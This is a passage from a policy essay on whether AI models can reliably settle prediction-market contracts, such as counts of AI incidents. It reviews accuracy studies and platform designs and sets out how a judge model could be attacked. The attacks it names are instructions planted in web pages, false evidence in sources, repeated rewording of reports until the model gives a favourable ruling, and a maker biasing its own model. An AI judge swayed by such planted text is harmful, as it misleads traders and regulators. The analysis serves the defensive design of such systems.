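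UMA's first AI agent was right only about 60% of the time. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth* (2025) reports that its second agent, the Optimistic Truth Bot, was right about 95% of the time when UMA left out early and ambiguous cases, and about 78% when it included them. The lower figure is more relevant to AI policy, where many cases would be ambiguous. In this trial, the bot ran alongside the people who propose answers and didn't settle any bets. UMA said it wanted a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide".

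According to a later post by UMA (2025), the bot also treats its answer as unsafe and tries again if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. This catches faulty data, but it also lets traders influence the judge. For example, when the price of Yes reached 96.5 cents in the bet on whether Trump had talked to Xi, the bot would have rejected No, which eventually won.

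### Agreeing with UMA's voters

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on a harder set of 259 Polymarket questions, which traders had disputed and UMA had since resolved. They gave the models Polymarket's rules and told them to search the web only for information available before UMA's decision. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted.

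DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 232 questions, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed almost as often, while GPT-4o agreed on 78% and a version of it built for web search on 71%. Qwen Max was fully consistent across its three runs on 96% of the questions, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.

These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters, who are sometimes wrong. A model that always agreed with them would have ruled that Ukraine had agreed to the minerals deal. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 questions and may have been right about some of them. Asking independent experts to rule on those 27 without seeing either answer would have been a much better test of whether the model was a better judge than the voters.

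There are two other reasons for caution. Many UMA disputes concern answers that someone proposed too early, so a disputed question isn't always a hard one. And the models were only told to ignore later information, so a model searching the web months afterwards could have come across a page that gave the result.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a contract's rules. They showed four models 549 disputed questions and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time and identified only about a third of the disputes.

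They conclude that events after a market opens matter more than its wording. That is probably true of premature proposals, which can happen however clear the rules are, but it is less convincing for the dispute over Zelensky's suit. A better test would leave out premature proposals and check whether models can spot contracts whose meaning people will dispute. Until someone runs such a test, a government shouldn't assume that a contract is safe because a model found nothing wrong with it.

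### Three models on Kalshi's questions

Kota, a student at Yale, tested whether several models would do better together than one alone. He used 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025 and took Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model read the same set of up to ten web sources for each question. The OpenAI model is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its results tables.

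The best single model scored 82.42%. When the three models voted, with more weight on confident answers, they scored 83.43%. Answering No every time would have scored 59%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, a simple majority vote should have reached about 91%. But they tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between 0.529 and 0.689. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

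Kota gives examples of these shared mistakes. One question asked whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. All three models found figures that implied cuts of about $825 billion, but answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law, although it had. Another question asked whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level. The sources contained only old forecasts, and all three models again answered No.

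Treating missing evidence as a No would be especially bad for an incident count. If nobody has published evidence that an AI system contributed to a death, the model will leave that death out, so a laboratory could lower the count by keeping quiet. Kota's models had to answer Yes or No, and he recommends letting them decline to answer when the evidence is too thin.

He also tried having the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider. This scored about 76%, which he attributes to confidently wrong models persuading the others. His figures don't support that explanation very well. The models changed only 88 answers after reading the others' arguments, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, whereas the debate system got about 87 fewer questions right than weighted voting. Most of the gap must have existed before the debate began,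 perhaps because the two systems used different prompts, so the result is weak evidence against letting models debate.

Kota's most useful finding is that agreement and confidence together show which answers to trust:

| | High average confidence | Low average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
| One model disagreed | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

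The most reliable group covers 47% of the questions, but it still contains 12 wrong answers that all three models gave with high confidence. This group would probably be smaller for AI policy, because the weighted vote got 92.9% of sports questions right but only 79.4% of political questions and 58% of questions about companies.

### A stronger system, and what a 5% error rate does to a count

Most of these models were old when the results came out. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used newer ones in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their company, FutureSearch, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, including 337 on regulation and other policy actions. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question. If they disagreed, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decided.

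A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. That is much lower than in the earlier tests, but the questions were easier to judge. FutureSearch had filtered about 14,000 candidate questions, keeping only those that one AI agent was very sure another could resolve.

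The system did worse when a question had no valid answer. The expert thought three of the 100 should have been cancelled because the required data wasn't available, but the system cancelled only one. The Gemini agents on their own wouldn't have cancelled any of the 1,499. They tended to rely on the short extracts in search results without checking whether the contract allowed that source.

All five tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But even a low error rate can be a problem when a contract depends on whether a count reaches a threshold. Suppose a contract pays out if at least 50 of 100 reported incidents are serious. The true number is 49, and a model classifies each incident correctly 95% of the time. On average, it misses about 2.5 serious incidents and counts about 2.5 minor ones as serious. These errors partly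 cancel out, but there is still about a 43% chance that the model's total is 50 or more and the wrong side gets paid. If the contract instead paid one cent per serious incident, the typical error would be about two cents.

### Nobody was trying to fool them

The biggest gap in all these tests is that nobody stood to gain from a wrong answer. Kota acknowledges this. In his system, all three models read the same sources, so a false page in the collection would reach all of them. He suggests adding fake documents to the evidence and measuring how quickly accuracy falls, but he didn't do this.

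People can mislead a model by editing the pages it reads, even though, as Hall argues, they can't easily edit its output the way they can edit a Wikipedia page. The altered map of Ukraine, one of his own examples, would have misled a fixed model as easily as a human voter. Hall acknowledges that someone could plant stories in a contract's named sources, and he recommends using several sources.

People can also influence the model directly by putting instructions in a web page. AI systems that read the web sometimes follow such instructions, which is a well-known weakness. According to ForkLog, Buterin warned that if AI allocates money to projects, people will try every way of getting it to give them all the money. He was responding to a demonstration of how someone could use a new ChatGPT feature to steal users' confidential information.

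That demonstration concerned private data. Neither it nor any of the five tests measures how often planted text would change the ruling on a bet. Before relying on a model, a government could find out by paying outsiders to attack it. They would get a fixed budget to plant false evidence in a copy of the web, and a prize for each ruling they reversed. The result would be a lower limit on the danger, because a laboratory with $100 million at stake could spend more than the testers.

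This kind of interference is also harder to notice than a bribe. When UMA's voters ruled against the evidence on the minerals deal, anyone could see that one wallet had cast a quarter of the votes, but a misled model produces a sensible-looking explanation that cites real pages.

### Practising on the judge

Traders can study a fixed model before betting, but so can anyone who wants to mislead it. Suppose a laboratory has to report an incident that might count as serious. It could write 100 accurate versions of the report that differ only in order and emphasis, run each through the chosen model, and submit one that the model judges "not serious". If each version independently has a 5% chance of getting that answer, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

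At half a cent per ruling, 10,000 attempts would cost $50, compared with about $30 million to control UMA's vote. A laboratory can't test successive drafts on a human panel, because the panel would remember the earlier ones.

The government could keep the prompt secret, or use several hidden models, as Abaluck would for his forecasts. But then traders couldn't inspect the judge, and Hall wanted it fixed mainly so that they could. As a compromise, the government could publish a list of 20 acceptable models and draw one at random after everyone has submitted their evidence. Traders could study the whole list, and the laboratory would need a report that worked on most of the models. This may help less than it seems, because Kota found that models often make the same mistakes, though he measured only accidental errors.

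Having an independent investigator write a standard description of every incident would help more, because the laboratory would then have no text to adjust. The laboratory could still choose what to tell the investigator.

### When the chosen model disappears

The licence contract lasts two years, and AI companies regularly withdraw old models. If the chosen model runs only on its maker's computers, the maker can withdraw it and make the contract impossible to settle as written. The contract could name a replacement, but traders would need to know how that model behaves too. If the contract instead lets someone choose a replacement later, that person gains much of the power that fixing the model was supposed to remove.

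Even if the model is still available when the market resolves, it will be out of date. A government that opened a two-year market in late 2024 might well have chosen GPT-4o, which agreed with UMA far less often than the newer models did in Wen and colleagues' test. So the government has to choose between a model that traders can study in advance and a better one that doesn't exist yet.

A prediction market could store a copy of an open model, which anybody can download. Gensyn offers this on Delphi, the betting platform it launched in April 2026. Delphi runs small open models in a special environment that produces exactly the same result on any computer. Gensyn's *Create a Market* gives Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct as an example. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues, in reply to Hall, that AI judges could fix prediction markets only if people can reproduce their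 decisions. Delphi also offers larger models that run on their makers' computers, but nobody can repeat those runs exactly.

Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges that reproducing a model's answer exactly proves little. The stored models can't search the web, so the market's creator looks up the facts and adds them to the prompt. Suppose the question is whether oil has passed $120 a barrel. If the price is $107 but the creator types $121, the model answers Yes, and anyone who repeats the run gets Yes too. They can see the false figure in the record, but the check confirms only that the model ran correctly.

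The creator also runs the prompt herself, pastes in the response and selects the outcome it indicates, according to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*. If the model's answers vary as much as GPT-4o's, she could run the prompt several times and paste in the answer she liked. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says that creators keep a position in their own markets, so she may well prefer one outcome.

The trial version of Delphi also let creators avoid losing bets by leaving their markets unsettled. If a creator didn't settle within 24 hours, she lost the money she had put in to start the market, and everyone else got a refund. Someone who had started a market with $1,000 and was about to lose a $20,000 bet from another account could have saved $19,000 by not settling. Since the launch, according to Gaspar in *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, traders in an unsettled market get the value of their bets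 at the closing price. A creator therefore gains less by missing the deadline if the price of her bet is already low.

Gensyn says its trial showed that vague prompts were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, so it now gives creators templates that ask for definitions, sources and edge cases. The templates should help with routine bets, but somebody still has to write a workable definition of a term like "serious incident".

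### A judge made by the company it is judging

In an AI policy market, the company that makes the model may be one of those whose incidents the model counts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all need a licence in the running example, and they make some of the models a government would most want to use. Hall treats biased training data as a remote danger, because an outsider would have to plant it long before the contract and couldn't be sure it would work. A company that trains the judge wouldn't face those obstacles. It could also change the model's instructions on its own computers, and people outside the company might not notice.

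None of the five tests checked whether models favour their makers, so they provide no evidence that models do. Traders could still suspect it, and they could easily suspect more bias without a licence, since a licence might let inspectors examine the model. That suspicion alone could lead the government to reject the licence, as it could with any judge traders expect to be biased.

A rival's model creates the opposite problem, since the rival might gain from making a competitor look dangerous. Stored open models are safer because outsiders can examine them and nobody can change them during the contract. But many of them come from companies that a government would distrust for other reasons. DeepSeek and Qwen, which did best in Wen and colleagues' test, are both Chinese, and an American government would find it hard to justify using them to judge how dangerous American laboratories are.

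A public body could train its own model for this job, or at least hold its own copy of a company's model and run it on public computers. It would also have to test whether the model judges the same incident differently when the company's name is changed. A government should require this test whichever model it chooses, because the test is inexpensive, but it wouldn't find a bias that appears only in rare circumstances.

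### Dividing the work between models and people

Kota recommends letting models settle the questions on which they confidently agree and sending the rest to people. By his figures, models would settle about 474 of every 1,000 questions and get about ten of those wrong, while people would handle the other 526. This looks sensible for a platform with thousands of small bets.

Letting the models decide which cases people see is riskier when someone wants a false ruling. A laboratory would try to make all three models confidently wrong, and if it succeeded, its case would never reach a person. Kota hopes that planted evidence would often fool only some of the models, so that their disagreement would flag the case. That is possible, but he didn't test it, and the models' shared sources make it less likely.

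Letting anyone appeal would fix part of this. A trader who thought the models were wrong could post a bond and send the case to people, as in Liu and colleagues' two-tier design. The bond should be small compared with the bets, or traders with little money couldn't afford to appeal. But someone has to know that the ruling is wrong, and if a laboratory has kept an incident out of the public record, traders may have no grounds for an appeal.

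The low price of a model's rulings also shouldn't count for much, because a government choosing a national AI policy can afford to pay people to do the work. FutureSearch's expert, working carefully with AI help, took 13 minutes per question on average. At that rate, one person could check 1,000 incident reports in about 217 hours. Real incidents would take longer, but even at a full day each, five people could finish in a year.

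### Checking a random sample

Ethereum's supporters run a deep funding programme that divides grants among the open-source projects Ethereum depends on. According to Gitcoin, a grants organisation, a map of these projects contains 40,000 links, too many for people to assess. Participants therefore submit models that estimate how important each link is, and a human jury evaluates a random sample of the links. The models that best match the jury's evaluations win prizes.

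This idea is called distilled human judgment. The post *Distilled Human Judgment* puts the number of jurors at about 50 to 70 for some 4,300 projects. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025) counts 611 votes from 51 jurors, about 12 each. Nobody knows in advance which links the jury will examine, so participants have to do well on all of them to win.

When a prize goes to the best model, one person can enter many models and hope that one scores well by luck. Somebody demonstrated an attack using multiple identities during the pilot, according to notes for a Greenpill Podcast episode. The organisers have since turned to betting, in which participants lose money on bad guesses as well as making it on good ones. *Deep Funding* explains that people bet on what value a project would get if the jury evaluated it. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a $350,000 round in which traders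 gain or lose depending on whether they moved prices towards the evaluators' judgments.

The blockchain arbitration service Kleros ran a smaller trial with films. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that 113 people traded on how Clément Lesaege would rate 16 films, five of which he then watched. He had announced that he would watch the three with the highest forecasts, so prices partly determined which bets counted. This is the problem from Othman and Sandholm's proof, and drawing all five films at random would have avoided it.

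If people check only some cases, the operator can scale up the payments to keep traders interested, as with the random choice of policies, but this has the same drawback. If people check 2% of cases and the operator multiplies each payment by 50, bribing a juror becomes 50 times more profitable in the cases she checks.

Random checks measure a model's overall accuracy well but are poor at catching a few deliberate errors. If a laboratory has slanted five of 1,000 incident reports and people recheck 20 at random, they have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the five. To deter cheating, a fine would have to be more than ten times what the laboratory gained. The laboratory or whoever ran the model would have to pay it, since the model owns nothing.

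The jury's judgments also need to be reliable. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the person who took over collecting those judgments for the $350,000 round, discusses incentive problems among jurors and describes an AI model built to help them vote. Such help could speed up the jurors' work, but it could also make the jury a weaker check on the forecasts. If similar models produce the forecasts and advise the jury, they will often agree even when both are wrong.

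A deep funding jury gives its opinion of how valuable a project is, so its answer is correct by definition, whereas a jury counting incidents could get the facts wrong. The trials therefore provide some evidence that people will bet on a jury's opinion, but very little about whether random checks would keep an incident register accurate.

### Which AI cases need people

A language model could safely read a published employment figure or check whether an official announcement came before a deadline. It could also read a benchmark score if the contract names the test setup. People can verify these answers in minutes, and a laboratory would find it hard to slant the evidence.

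People should decide whether a weakened law still counts as the promised licence, because that requires a judgment about the law's purpose. They should also decide which borderline harms are serious and whether an AI model substantially contributed to an attack. In the GPT-7 contract, the deciding evidence would be in OpenAI's private logs. A model acting as judge can't order the company to hand them over, and if it treats missing evidence as a No, the company gains by refusing. Cases that involve the judging model's maker should also go to people, however clear they look.

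The number of cases people need to review depends on the contract. If a model counts 20 serious incidents and the limit is 50, a few errors can't change the result, so checking a random sample is enough to confirm that the model isn't badly wrong. If it counts 47, people should review every case. When a contract pays by the incident, any error in the count changes the payout, but by much less than an error that changes the result of a contract with a limit.

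Models would be most useful for finding incidents that nobody has reported. They could search news stories, court filings and customer complaints in many languages and pass possible cases to the panel. Passing on a wrong case would only waste some of the panel's time, so a government could let a model add cases to the panel's list but never remove one. Someone who bet on a high count might give the model many false reports, but a person would still have to accept each one before it counted.
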